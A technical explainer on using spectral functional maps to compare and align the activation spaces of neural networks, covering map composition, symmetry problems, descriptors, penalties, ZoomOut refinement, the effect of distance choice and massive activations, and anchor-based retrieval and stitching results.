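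Whether C is orthogonal becomes informative when the bases are truncated to k eigenvectors, because Φ_YΦ_Yᵀ is then no longer the identity and keeps only the part of a function that lies in the span of Y's basis. C then preserves the length of every function in X's basis only if all of them, after reordering, lie in that span. An orthogonal C of size k therefore means that the two spectral bases span the same functions after reordering. For the photographs with k = 2, CᵀC has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and the second entry is below 1 because of the swap.

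A C that comes from a one-to-one pairing also has no singular value above 1, because reordering preserves the length of a function and truncation can only shorten it. An estimated C can have larger singular values unless the estimation method prevents it.

### Composing maps

Given a map from X to Y and another from Y to Z, multiplying the matrices gives a map from X to Z:

$$C_{XZ}\approx C_{YZ}\,C_{XY}.$$

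Composing functional maps by multiplying their matrices is exact in the complete basis. Sarkar lists composition as an advantage of functional maps, since a new model would need a map to only one model in a collection to be connected to all of them. In a truncated basis, however, the product loses anything the middle space cannot represent. For example, going from the first layer of photographs to the second and back with k = 2 gives a matrix with 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal, whereas the direct map from the first layer to itself is the identity. Long chains of maps can therefore make two models look less alike than they are.

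Composition also helps to find mistakes. Ovsjanikov and colleagues estimated maps between all pairs of 11 human shapes and found that most of the maps with large errors sent the left side of the body to the right. They then composed maps around cycles of three shapes, which should give the identity if the maps are correct, and replaced maps that failed this test with compositions through other shapes. Afterwards, only one shape still had noticeable errors. The same check would work for three networks, even without known pairs to compare against.

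### Twelve months on a circle

Symmetry causes a problem that checking for orthogonality cannot detect. Suppose a layer places its activations for the twelve month names evenly around a circle, and the graph joins each month to the ones before and after it with weight 1. The eigenvalues of D − W are 2 − 2cos(30°·m) for m from 0 to 6. Each eigenvalue except the first and last has two independent eigenvectors, a cosine and a sine with m full waves around the circle.

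| Waves (m) | Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors | Effect on C of a shift by one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | entry of 1 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 2 | rotation by 30° |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | rotation by 60° |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | rotation by 90° |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | rotation by 120° |
| 5 | 3.732 | 2 | rotation by 150° |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | entry of −1 |

Now let a second model have the same circle, and pair each month with the following one: January with February, February with March, and so on. This pairing preserves all the edges, so it is an isometry. Moving a wave with m cycles by one month changes its phase by 30°·m, so C has the block

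$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(30^\circ m)&-\sin(30^\circ m)\\ \sin(30^\circ m)&\cos(30^\circ m)\end{pmatrix}$$

for each pair of eigenvectors. C is orthogonal and commutes with the Laplacians, but it is not diagonal. In the block for m = 3, the diagonal entries are both zero. A test that looked only for large diagonal entries would therefore miss a perfect isometry.

The circle of twelve months has 24 symmetries, 12 rotations and 12 reflections, and each gives an orthogonal C that commutes with the Laplacians. Only one of them pairs every month with itself. The reflection that pairs January and July with themselves but swaps February with December gives a diagonal matrix with entries of 1 and −1. An isometry with distinct eigenvalues would give the same pattern, so this matching cannot be identified as wrong from C alone. Of the roughly 479 million ways to pair twelve months with twelve months, only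 the 24 symmetries give an orthogonal C when k = 3. This is because the second and third eigenvectors place the months at the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon, and an orthogonal C must map those corners onto each other by a rotation or reflection.

Choosing k = 2 would keep only one eigenvector of the first pair. If that is the cosine in both spaces, the shift by one month would give diagonal entries of 1 and 0.866, so an exact isometry would look imperfect. Truncating where there is a clear gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next avoids this. Ovsjanikov and colleagues point out that the span of the first k eigenfunctions is then stable under near-isometries.

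Outside information can break the symmetry. Pairing January with January leaves two of the 24 symmetries, the correct matching and its mirror image. Also pairing February with February leaves only the correct matching. Using July instead of February would not help, because the mirror image also pairs July with itself. In practice, the activations for months would not be perfectly evenly spaced, and the irregularities might identify the correct matching if both models shared them.

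Mirror-image matches are a familiar problem with 3D shapes. Ren, Poulenard and colleagues (2018) show a pair of shapes for which a functional map refined by the 2012 method swaps left and right. Melzi and colleagues deliberately look for such a match, to map a human body to its own mirror image. The first four eigenfunctions of a human shape have a consistent pattern of symmetry, so a 4-by-4 diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, −1 and −1 is a good first guess for this map.

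### Descriptors for unknown pairs

When P is unknown, the usual method is to find a C that maps known functions on X, called descriptors, to their counterparts on Y. The coefficients of the q descriptors on X form the columns of a k-by-q matrix A, and those of their counterparts on Y form the columns of a matrix B. The goal is for CA to be as close to B as possible. Researchers have used three main kinds of descriptor on activations, which differ in how much prior knowledge they require.

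Anchors give the most direct descriptors. For each anchor pair, one function on X gives each input's distance from the anchor, and the matching function on Y gives each input's distance from the anchor's partner. Fumero and colleagues measure distance by the angle between activations or the length of the shortest path through the graph. Sarkar replaces the distance with a smooth bump centred on the anchor.

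Class labels require no paired points. The descriptor for each class is its label function, and the two spaces can use different inputs as long as both sets have labels. With suitable geometry, even coarse labels can determine the matching. On the two circles of months, for example, the labels "spring" (March to May) and "summer" (June to August) rule out every symmetry except the correct matching, although neither identifies a single month.

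Heat kernel signatures need neither pairs nor labels. At each point i, the signature is

$$\mathrm{HKS}_\tau(i)=\sum_j e^{-\lambda_j\tau}\,\phi_j(i)^2,$$

which equals the amount of heat left at i after time τ if one unit of heat starts there and spreads along the edges. (The equality is exact when the sum includes all eigenvectors.) Short times reflect a point's immediate surroundings, and long times reflect its position in the graph as a whole. The squares remove the arbitrary signs of the eigenvectors. Since the signature depends only on the graph, it cannot distinguish points that a symmetry exchanges. All twelve months have the same signature, so on the circle this descriptor is useless. When Fumero and colleagues compared descriptors on two image autoencoders that differed only in their initialisation, distances to ten anchors worked best.

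Each descriptor gives k equations, and C has k² unknown entries. With k = 50, five anchors give 250 equations for 2,500 unknowns, so many matrices fit the descriptors perfectly. Determining C from descriptors alone requires at least 50 independent ones. Melzi and colleagues reach the same count for ideal data, where k paired points fully determine a k-by-k map.

### The penalties

Fumero and colleagues make up for the missing equations with two penalties:

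$$\min_C\ \|CA-B\|_F^2+\alpha\,\|\Lambda_YC-C\Lambda_X\|_F^2+\beta\sum_s\|S_s^{Y}C-CS_s^{X}\|_F^2.$$

Here Λ_X and Λ_Y are diagonal matrices of the retained eigenvalues, S_s is a matrix that depends on the s-th descriptor, and α and β set the weight of each penalty.

The Laplacian penalty, with weight α, favours maps that commute with the two Laplacians. Multiplying by Λ_Y scales the rows of C and multiplying by Λ_X scales its columns, so the penalty is a sum over individual entries:

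$$\|\Lambda_YC-C\Lambda_X\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2\left(\lambda_i^Y-\lambda_j^X\right)^2.$$

The penalty on an entry is zero if it connects functions with equal eigenvalues, and large if it connects a slow function to a fast one. For the months, the penalty multiplies the square of an entry by 0.54 if the entry maps a one-wave function to a two-wave function, and by 13.9 if it maps a one-wave function to a six-wave function.

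In the complete basis, the penalty for an actual pairing equals ‖L_YP − PL_X‖², which adds up the differences between the two graphs. In the photograph example, the swap removes two edges and creates two others, so the penalty is 8. With k = 2, the penalty drops to zero because the remaining block is diagonal and the eigenvalues are the same in both layers. A low Laplacian penalty on a truncated map therefore does not prove that the pairing is an isometry. The zero matrix also has zero penalty, so the descriptors have to determine C.

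Sarkar uses the Laplacian penalty with weight 0.1 and replaces the descriptor penalty with 0.001 times the sum of the squared entries of C, which keeps the entries small. With these weights, the Laplacian penalty on an entry exceeds the size penalty only when the entry's two eigenvalues differ by more than 0.1. At the average eigenvalue spacing in Sarkar's image model (0.013), the Laplacian penalty therefore does little to stop each function from mixing with its seven or so nearest neighbours on either side. Sarkar solves for all 2,500 entries of C in one system of equations, but the rows of C do not interact in this objective, so 50 separate systems with 50 unknowns each would give the same answer.

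The penalty with weight β uses each descriptor a second time. For a descriptor f, the matrix S = Φᵀdiag(f)Φ multiplies a function by f point by point and converts the result back to spectral coefficients. The penalty is small if multiplying by f in X and then applying C gives nearly the same result as applying C first and then multiplying by the counterpart of f in Y. Any map that comes from a pairing of points has this property in the complete basis, because reordering two lists and then multiplying them entry by entry gives the same result as multiplying them first and then reordering the product.

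When the descriptor is the dog label, the first term of the objective only requires the map to send that label on X to the same label on Y. The descriptor penalty, which Nogneng and Ovsjanikov introduced for 3D shapes in 2017, also requires the map to send every function that is zero outside the dogs on X to one that is zero outside the dogs on Y, at least approximately. It contributes k² equations per descriptor instead of k, which helps explain how Fumero and colleagues can use only a handful of anchors. Not all of these equations are independent, and truncation makes them approximate.

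None of these terms distinguishes between two matchings that fit equally well. If two matrices satisfy all the equations, so does their average, because the equations are linear. Suppose the only descriptor on the months is the indicator function of January, and a very small size penalty determines whatever is left open. With all twelve eigenvectors and the Laplacian penalty, the solution is the average of the correct map and its mirror image about January. It sends the indicator function of February to a function that is one half on February and one half on December.

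Ovsjanikov and colleagues obtained a blended map like this between two horses when their descriptors did not distinguish left from right. They added correspondences to find the map that swaps the two sides, then subtracted it from the blended map to get the correct one. For the months, twice the blended map minus the mirror-image map is exactly the identity.

### Recovering point matches

An estimated C relates functions, but many applications need to know which points correspond. The function that is 1 on input i of X has coefficients equal to row i of Φ_X. Applying C to this row gives the predicted coefficients of the partner's indicator function, and row j of Φ_Y gives the actual coefficients for each candidate j. The best match is the nearest row:

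$$T(i)=\arg\min_j\ \bigl\|C\,\Phi_X(i,:)^{\top}-\Phi_Y(j,:)^{\top}\bigr\|.$$

This works because the distance between two lists of coefficients equals the distance between the functions they describe. According to 3diglab's online guide *Functional Maps*, a truncated basis represents such single-point functions only approximately. Even a very rough approximation can be good enough. With k = 3, the basis on the circle retains only 25% of the squared length of a single month's indicator, but if C is correct, the nearest row still always identifies the right month because the twelve rows are all different. With the blended map from the previous example, however, February and December are equally close, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

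The search can also run the other way, matching each point of Y to the nearest transformed point of X. The two directions may give different matches when C is inexact, and in either direction several points may be matched to the same point. On ten pairs of human shapes, the refined matches of Melzi and colleagues still left about 24% of the target surface without a match. Anyone who needs a one-to-one pairing has to impose it separately.

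Conventions for the direction of C differ in this step and are easy to mix up. Fumero and colleagues define C from X to Y in their objective but write the recovery step for a map from Y to X. Transposing C gives the map in the opposite direction if C comes from a one-to-one pairing, but usually not if C is an estimate.

### ZoomOut refinement

A small C is easier to estimate than a large one, but it contains only coarse information. ZoomOut, the refinement method of Melzi and colleagues, enlarges the map step by step:

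1. Start with a k-by-k matrix C. For each point of Y, find the nearest point of X by comparing the rows of Φ_Y with the transformed rows of Φ_X.
2. Write these matches as a matrix Π with a single 1 in each row, and compute a new map Φ_YᵀΠΦ_X with k + 1 eigenvectors in each basis.
3. Repeat with the larger map until it reaches the desired size.

The added row and column need no new descriptors because a full set of matches determines every entry of C, including the high-frequency ones. The low-frequency map produces rough matches, which give a slightly more detailed map. That map then improves the matches. Melzi and colleagues start with 4 to 20 eigenfunctions on shapes and go up to 200.

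They derive the procedure from the following measure of error, which they try to minimise over maps that come from point matches:

$$E(C)=\sum_k\frac1k\,\|C_k^{\top}C_k-I\|_F^2,$$

where C_k is the block formed by the first k rows and columns. Making E zero requires every one of these blocks to be orthogonal, which is much stricter than requiring it of the whole matrix. The 1-by-1 block must be 1 or −1. An orthogonal 2-by-2 block with such a corner has zeros beside and below it, and continuing in this way forces C to be diagonal. For the swapped photographs, the complete C is orthogonal but E is 0.21, because the blocks of size 2 and 3 are not orthogonal.

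Melzi and colleagues prove that E is zero exactly for isometries, provided that the two shapes have the same eigenvalues and none of them repeats. The circle of months has repeated eigenvalues. Shifting by one month is an isometry, but its E is above zero because some blocks include only one eigenvector of a pair.

On 300 pairs of human shapes, ZoomOut reduced the average matching error of the initial maps by 77%, compared with 20% for the 2012 refinement method. The 2012 method also alternates between matching points and updating C, but it keeps the size of C fixed and requires C to be orthogonal. ZoomOut still needs a reasonable starting map, and Melzi and colleagues report that random ones give poor results. In another test, they ran ZoomOut 100 times, adding random noise to a 4-by-4 starting map each time. The final matches were nearly identical in 94 runs, but the other six mixed up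 symmetric parts of the body. They also report that ZoomOut fails on shapes that are far from isometric.

Both studies of neural networks use ZoomOut after estimating C. Sarkar increases the number of eigenvectors from 50 to 100 in five steps and replaces C with the nearest orthogonal matrix at each step, a replacement deliberately left out of the original method. This makes every singular value equal to 1, even if the two truncated bases span quite different functions. The refined map may still be useful for finding matches, but its orthogonality comes from the algorithm and is not evidence about the two networks.

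## Which coordinate frames the method ignores and which it depends on

A functional map does not refer to individual neurons, and Fumero and colleagues present it as a way to measure the "intrinsic similarity" of two spaces. In geometry, a property of a curved set is intrinsic if it depends only on distances measured within the set. A network does not come with such distances, so researchers take them from the activations, and the result depends on the coordinates and distance they use. The entries of the map's matrix C also depend on a second set of coordinates, the eigenvectors of each graph, which are partly arbitrary even when the graph is fixed.

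### Changes to the activations that leave the graph intact

The neighbour lists depend only on the order of the distances, so any change that preserves this order preserves every edge. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) also relies on distance order, scoring two spaces by the share of triplets for which "A is closer to B than to C" is true in both or false in both. If no distances are tied, the score is 1 exactly when the two spaces have the same neighbour lists at every size. Rotation, translation and uniform scaling preserve the order of straight-line distances, but general invertible linear maps do not. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares language-model activations by neighbour ranks and lists the same three invariances.

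The table shows how the graph responds to each kind of change and whether a next layer of the form σ(XW + β) could undo the change by adjusting W and β.

| Change to the activations | Can the next layer undo it? | Euclidean graph | Cosine graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating, reflecting or reordering the axes | yes | unchanged | unchanged |
| Adding the same vector to every point | yes, through β | unchanged | changes |
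| Multiplying everything by one positive number | yes | same edges, and same weights if σ adapts | unchanged |
| Multiplying each point by its own positive number | only if it normalises each point first | changes | unchanged |
| Stretching or shearing the axes | yes | changes | changes |
| Bending that preserves short distances | not in general | almost unchanged | can change |

The condition on the weights is needed for uniform scaling because, with a fixed kernel width, all edges would weaken as the activations grow. Maiorca notes that global rescaling keeps the same edges but preserves their weights only if the distance is scale-invariant. Sarkar's kernel width preserves the weights under Euclidean distance because it is an average of neighbour distances and so scales with them.

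The last row matters because the method uses a graph in order to handle bending. Cosine distance ranks neighbours exactly as Euclidean distance does after every point is scaled to unit length. If the rolled-up strip winds around the origin, this scaling puts points from different turns on top of each other. A cosine graph would then join the turns, and the method would lose its expected advantage over linear tools.

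Stretching changes both graphs, even though the network can compensate for it completely. Suppose one neuron encodes species (0 for cats, 2 for dogs), another encodes colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), and the sample has one photograph of each combination. With one neighbour per point and Euclidean distance, the graph joins the two cats and the two dogs, and the first two eigenvectors span the constant function and the species label. If the colour neuron's output is multiplied by ten, the graph instead joins the two red animals and the two blue ones, and the colour label replaces the species label in that span. A next layer that divides its weights for the colour neuron by ten gives the same output as before.

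Many language models contain an example of this. They rescale each token's activation vector to a fixed length, multiply each channel (one coordinate of the vector) by a learned factor, and then apply a weight matrix. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weight matrix can absorb the learned factors. Recording activations just before or just after multiplying by these factors can therefore give different graphs for the same computation.

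"Intrinsic" is therefore accurate only after someone has chosen a distance. Fumero and colleagues acknowledge this in a more careful definition of their similarity, as a measure of how far two spaces are from an isometry with respect to the metric used to build the graph. They also describe shortest-path distance along the graph as agnostic about that metric. But the paths can only follow edges chosen using that metric, so in the species and colour example they would change with the graph.

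### Taking the distance from the output

One way to ignore everything that later layers can undo is to measure distances by their effect on the output. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, do this with a pullback metric. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations, a small step δ has squared length

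$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}G\,J\,\delta,$$

where G defines distance in the output space. If an invertible matrix A maps each activation vector z to Az and the later layers undo it, δ becomes Aδ and J becomes JA⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so the length stays the same.

Yu and colleagues approximated the distance between two inputs by mapping the straight line between their activations into the output space and measuring the length of the resulting curve. They built relative representations from these distances and tested them on pairs of vision models, using a retrieval score with a maximum of 1. On ImageNet, cosine similarity scored 0.22 on average, distances from a classifier's outputs scored 0.41, and distances from a decoder trained to recognise individual images scored 0.57. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same three scores were 0.13, 0.05 and 0.39.

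The classifier probably did badly on CIFAR-10 because its outputs mostly encode the class, so they do little to distinguish one dog photograph from another. A pullback metric removes the dependence on activation coordinates but introduces a dependence on the task. A graph could use the pullback distance too, though Fumero and colleagues and Sarkar both used ordinary distances between activations.

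### Outliers in transformer activations

The choice of distance has large effects in transformers because values in a few channels can be far larger than in the rest. Sun and colleagues describe *massive activations*, which exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude but occur in only a few tokens and channels. Early blocks create them, and late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at block 4 of 64 and persist until block 62 in the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output.

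Massive activations also occur in vision models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they emerge early in GPT, Pythia and vision transformers, but grow gradually from layer to layer in ResNet18, a convolutional network. In a small vision transformer, they appear in the token that summarises the whole image, which researchers often use as the image's representation.

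What outliers do to the graph depends on how researchers turn each input into a point:

- **One summary token per input.** If every point has the same large value in one channel, that channel adds nothing to Euclidean distances but pushes all cosines towards 1. With a value ten times the length of the rest of the vector, two points that are otherwise perpendicular have a cosine of 0.99. The order of the cosines then approaches the order of Euclidean distances in the other channels, so cosine distance stops ignoring the lengths of those parts.
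- **An average over tokens.** Suppose typical activations are about 1, and the first token of every text has a value of 10,000 in one channel. Averaging gives 1,000 for a text of 10 tokens and 500 for one of 20. The gap of 500 is far more than about 4,000 ordinary channels would contribute (around 90 for unrelated vectors), so a text's Euclidean neighbours would mostly be texts of similar length.
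- **Every token as a separate point.** Tokens with massive activations form a tight group far from all the others. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) finds that such tokens have high cosine similarity even across different images, and proves that vectors sharing one coordinate converge in direction as it grows. One of the slowest eigenvectors may then do little more than mark this group.

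Outliers can also affect the weights between ordinary points. If 10 of 1,000 points are 100 times as far from their 15th neighbour as usual, Sarkar's kernel width roughly doubles. The weight of a typical 15th neighbour then rises from 0.37 to 0.78, so the weights of near and far neighbours differ less.

Centring removes whatever is constant across the sample. According to *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), in models with strong massive activations the mean activation is concentrated on the outlier channels, so centring can greatly improve cosine distance. Centring does not change Euclidean distance, and it cannot remove an outlier that varies between inputs, such as the one that encodes text length.

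Whitening goes further by rescaling the centred data to have the same variance in every direction. If there are more inputs than neurons and no neuron is redundant, whitening X and whitening XA give the same points up to a rotation, for any invertible A. A Euclidean graph of whitened activations is therefore unaffected by stretching and shearing, like CCA, and has the same weaknesses.

When there are at least as many independent neurons as inputs, whitening makes every pair of points equally far apart. Distances can be nearly equal even with fewer neurons. With 1,000 inputs and 768 neurons, as for Sarkar's image model, squared distances after whitening would typically vary by only about 2% if all points were equally far from the mean. Neighbour lists based on such small differences would be fragile.

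Researchers disagree about whether massive activations have a function in the network. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, which did not make the language model worse, and see their overlap with another quirk of attention as a by-product of the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gives models a protected channel for the answer and finds that massive activations reappear inside it, which it takes as evidence that they do have a function. If they can be suppressed without harming the model, two equally good models might have very different raw graphs for reasons unrelated to what they encode about the inputs.

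*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tracks average cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour distances through the layers of language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, and finds that the two follow very different patterns. These are averages, so they do not show how many individual neighbours would change between the two distances.

### Signs, order and rotations of the eigenvectors

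The sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, and flipping it negates the corresponding row or column of C. Eigenvectors with close eigenvalues can rotate into each other, and a small change in the sample can swap their order, which swaps the corresponding rows or columns.

Suppose two eigenvalues differ by g, and a small change to the graph adds a coupling ε between their eigenvectors. The eigenvectors then rotate by an angle θ with

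$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{g}.$$

When the gap g between two eigenvalues is 0.013, the average spacing in Sarkar's image model, a coupling of 0.013 rotates their eigenvectors by 32°. A 2-by-2 block of C that was the identity then has 0.85 on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of magnitude 0.53. If the gap is ten times larger, the same coupling rotates the eigenvectors by only 6°.

Sign changes, swaps and rotations all have the same form. They replace Φ_X by Φ_X R_X and Φ_Y by Φ_Y R_Y, where R_X and R_Y are orthogonal k-by-k matrices, and C becomes

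$$C'=R_Y^{\top}\,C\,R_X.$$

Multiplying C by orthogonal matrices does not change its singular values, so its rank and the sum of its squared entries also stay the same. The map on functions, Φ_Y C Φ_Xᵀ, and the point matches are also unchanged because the orthogonal matrices cancel.

Unlike the singular values, the diagonal depends on the choice of eigenvectors. Swapping two eigenvectors in one space turns an identity block into one with zeros on the diagonal. As with the one-month shift on the circle, the diagonal changes but both singular values are still 1. A strong diagonal therefore suggests that two spaces have similar slow functions in a similar order, but a weak diagonal could mean either that the spaces differ or that the eigenvectors have mixed. Looking at a wider band around the diagonal helps, since mixing mainly affects eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues.

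The functional map's singular values are stable only if any mixing of eigenvectors stays within the k retained ones. If k is 50 and eigenvectors 50 and 51 swap places in one space, one singular value can drop from 1 to 0 even though the spaces have barely changed. This is another reason to truncate at a clear gap between eigenvalues.

### The MNIST noise test

Fumero and colleagues tested how the choice of distance affects C. They made a second space by rotating a network's embeddings of MNIST test images (handwritten digits) and adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. They computed functional maps between the two spaces using cosine graphs and Euclidean graphs. Without noise, the maps were diagonal. As the noise increased, the maps from cosine graphs kept their structure better than those from Euclidean graphs. Maps with more structure also tended to be better for retrieving the matching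 image.

This result favours cosine distance for one kind of disturbance on one simple dataset. The rotation changed neither graph, so the comparison measured only robustness to noise. Shifting every embedding by the same vector would have altered the cosine graph but not the Euclidean one. The test also didn't include unequal scaling, which alters both graphs and is common in transformers. Some of the visible loss of structure may have come from eigenvectors mixing within the basis, which would not have affected retrieval.

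### When the samples cover different content

All of this assumes that the two samples cover the same content. They do when both networks process the same inputs, but they may not when researchers match separate samples, for example by using class labels as descriptors.

*Partial Functional Correspondence* (Rodolà, Cosmo and colleagues, 2015) analyzes how the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a 3D shape change when parts are missing. If a shape consisted of two disconnected pieces, its eigenvalues would be those of both pieces merged into one sorted list. Each eigenvector of one piece, extended with zeros on the other, would also be an eigenvector of the whole shape, but further down the list. *Non-Rigid Puzzles* (2020) calls this eigenfunction interleaving. When the pieces are joined, the pattern still holds approximately, with larger errors if the cut between them is long or runs through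 places where the eigenvectors interact strongly.

This interleaving produces the slanted diagonal in C. The diagonal's slope is r/k, where r is the number of the part's eigenvalues below the largest eigenvalue retained for the whole shape. In one example with k = 50, r was 21, so about 21 singular values are large and the rest are near zero. A low total can therefore reflect missing content even if the shared part matches perfectly.

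Rodolà and colleagues find the map by alternating between two steps. They estimate C with penalties that favour the expected slant and rank, then estimate which region of the whole shape corresponds to the part, favouring a region of the right area with a short boundary. As more of the shape was missing, the error of the 2012 method grew, while theirs stayed nearly constant. Using more eigenfunctions improved their results but worsened those of the 2012 method. Missing parts are still difficult for newer methods, and *On Unsupervised Partial Shape Correspondence* (2023) analyses the problems they cause for functional maps.

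Fumero and colleagues suggest extending this approach to activations, but estimating r from the eigenvalues could fail there. For example, if eight photographs lie along a path, the eigenvalues of D − W are 0, 0.152, 0.586, 1.235, 2, 2.765, 3.414 and 3.848. The first four photographs alone give every second value, 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414, which correctly indicates that half the path is missing. But if the second sample instead has eight photographs taken closer together along that first half, its graph is again a path of eight nodes, so it has the same eigenvalues as the whole even though half the path is missing.

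The same cancellation occurs approximately in higher dimensions when both samples have the same number of inputs and neighbours, because the sample from the smaller region is denser. The problem does not arise on 3D shapes, because the surface mesh supplies real areas and lengths. When both samples of activations have class labels, a simpler remedy is to remove classes that occur in only one sample before building the graphs.

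## Matching two models from a few known pairs

Most tests of functional maps on neural networks give the method a few known pairs, called anchors, and measure how well it matches the remaining points. The two main studies got very different results. Fumero and colleagues matched two sets of word embeddings almost perfectly from five anchors. Sarkar matched photographs to captions, and even with 500 anchors the functional map found the right caption for only 4.3% of the photographs, far fewer than simpler methods did.

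Both studies rank all the candidates in the other space by how close they are to the query. Sarkar uses *recall at 1*, the share of queries whose correct partner ranks first. Fumero and colleagues use the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the correct partner's rank. The MRR is 1 if the correct partner always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

### Word embeddings

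FastText and Word2Vec are separately trained sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Fumero and colleagues took 20,000 English words that occur in both. They built the two graphs from 2,000 of these words, chosen at random, and kept the other 18,000 for testing. Their best method has four steps:

1. Estimate C from the anchors and refine it with ZoomOut.
2. Use C to match each of the 2,000 graph words in one space to a graph word in the other.
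3. Fit an orthogonal map to these 2,000 estimated pairs, as if they were all anchors.
4. Apply the orthogonal map to the 18,000 test words and rank the candidates.

A second version, "LFM space", describes each test word by its distances to the graph words, converts these distances to 50 spectral coefficients, and compares the coefficients after applying C. It does not use an orthogonal map. The table gives the MRR of both versions and of two methods that use only the anchors.

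| Method | 2 anchors | 5 | 25 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Orthogonal map alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| LFM space | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LFM plus orthogonal map | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An MRR of 0.99 means that the correct partner ranked first for at least about 98% of the words, since every other word has a reciprocal rank of at most one half. The method fails completely with two anchors. From five anchors on, the score stays the same to two decimals, which is consistent with ZoomOut reaching the same map each time.

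Fitting an orthogonal map directly to five anchors is unlikely to work. The usual pretrained versions of both embeddings have 300 coordinates, and a rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 free parameters. Five pairs determine how the map acts on only five of the 300 directions. The functional map expands the five pairs to 2,000, and enough of those are correct for the orthogonal fit to work.

Having too few pairs caused a different problem for the general linear map. Its MRR rose to 0.77 with 150 anchors, then fell to 0.01 with 300. At 300 anchors, the map has exactly as many equations as unknowns for each output coordinate, so it probably fitted every small mismatch between the anchors and became very inaccurate elsewhere. When it was fitted to the 2,000 pairs from the functional map, its MRR was 0.99.

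The score in LFM space stops at 0.85 because of truncation, not errors in C, since a map computed from the true pairs gave the same score. Fifty coefficients don't distinguish all 18,000 words, whereas the orthogonal map uses all the original coordinates.

The last column of the table matters most for judging whether functional maps find structure that linear tools miss. With 300 anchors, an orthogonal map reaches 0.97 without a graph, so the two embedding spaces are nearly rotations of each other. The functional map needed fewer anchors, but the relation it helped find was linear.

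### The same 2,000 words in both graphs

The functional map also used information that the other methods did not. Both graphs contain the same 2,000 words, so every node has a partner and both samples cover the same meanings equally densely, although the method is not given the pairing. If Fumero and colleagues had drawn 2,000 words separately for each space, only about 200 would have appeared in both graphs. Someone with two models and two separate datasets would face that situation or a worse one.

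With five anchors, the orthogonal map and the relative representations used ten vectors, while the functional map used 4,000. Linear methods can use unpaired points too, for example by fitting a rotation to the anchors, matching every word to its nearest neighbour after rotating, refitting the rotation to those matches, and repeating. The word test includes no such baseline, so its results can't separate the benefit of the spectral basis from that of the 2,000 extra words.

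### Bird photographs

Fumero and colleagues ran a similar retrieval test with pretrained image encoders instead of word embeddings, using CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Method | 5 anchors | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Orthogonal map alone | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| LFM plus orthogonal map | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The functional map helps most at 50 anchors, where it quadruples the MRR. At five anchors the gain is real but of little practical use, since an MRR of 0.05 is equivalent to always ranking the right photograph twentieth. By 250 anchors the advantage has almost disappeared.

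The functional map needs many more anchors here than in the word test, and its best score is much lower. The photographs are harder to tell apart, and 50 eigenvectors cannot represent 200 species separately. But the orthogonal map reaches about the same score with 250 anchors, so truncation may not be the main limit. The encoders may place individual photographs of the same species too differently for any rotation to match them.

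### Stitching image encoders

Stitching is easier than retrieval, which requires finding the exact partner of a point, because the activations only have to land in the classifier's region for the right class. Fumero and colleagues used four pretrained image encoders (three vision transformers of different sizes and DINOv2). They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the activations of one encoder, then applied it to another encoder's activations after transforming them with an orthogonal map. They compared maps fitted to the anchors alone with maps fitted to the pairs that the functional map had found among 3,000 graph points.

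The test covered CIFAR100 with both coarse and fine labels, ImageNet, CUB, MNIST and AgNews, a set of news articles. The encoders that Fumero and colleagues list handle only images, so the AgNews results must come from other encoders. They report that the orthogonal map needs more than 50 anchors to match the functional map.

Maiorca, from the same group, gives more detail in the later thesis. The functional map helps on every dataset with 5 or 10 anchors, and it still helps on CIFAR100, ImageNet and CUB with 250. The orthogonal map alone matches or beats it from about 50 anchors on AgNews and MNIST, and at 500 on CIFAR100. The thesis describes the method as highly effective with up to 10 anchors, whereas the 2024 paper put the limit at 50.

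The crossover occurs because a direct fit keeps improving with more anchors, each of which adds a pair that is certainly correct. But the functional map fits its rotation to 3,000 estimated pairs, some of them wrong, and using 50 eigenvectors limits how accurate those pairs can become. According to both accounts, the hardest combinations paired DINOv2, which learned without labels, with a transformer trained to classify.

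Fumero and colleagues ran a smaller test on autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They joined the encoder of one autoencoder to the decoder of another trained from a different random seed, using 10 anchors for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. The reconstructions looked better with the functional map than with an orthogonal map alone, but this was a comparison by eye.

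### Labels in place of anchors

The stitching test also included a version with no anchors, which used class labels as the descriptors. Fumero and colleagues report strong performance with both coarse and fine labels. Two photographs of the same class have identical descriptors, so any matching within a class has to come from the graphs. Mismatches within a class hardly matter for stitching, because an orthogonal map fitted to them still sends each class to roughly the right place.

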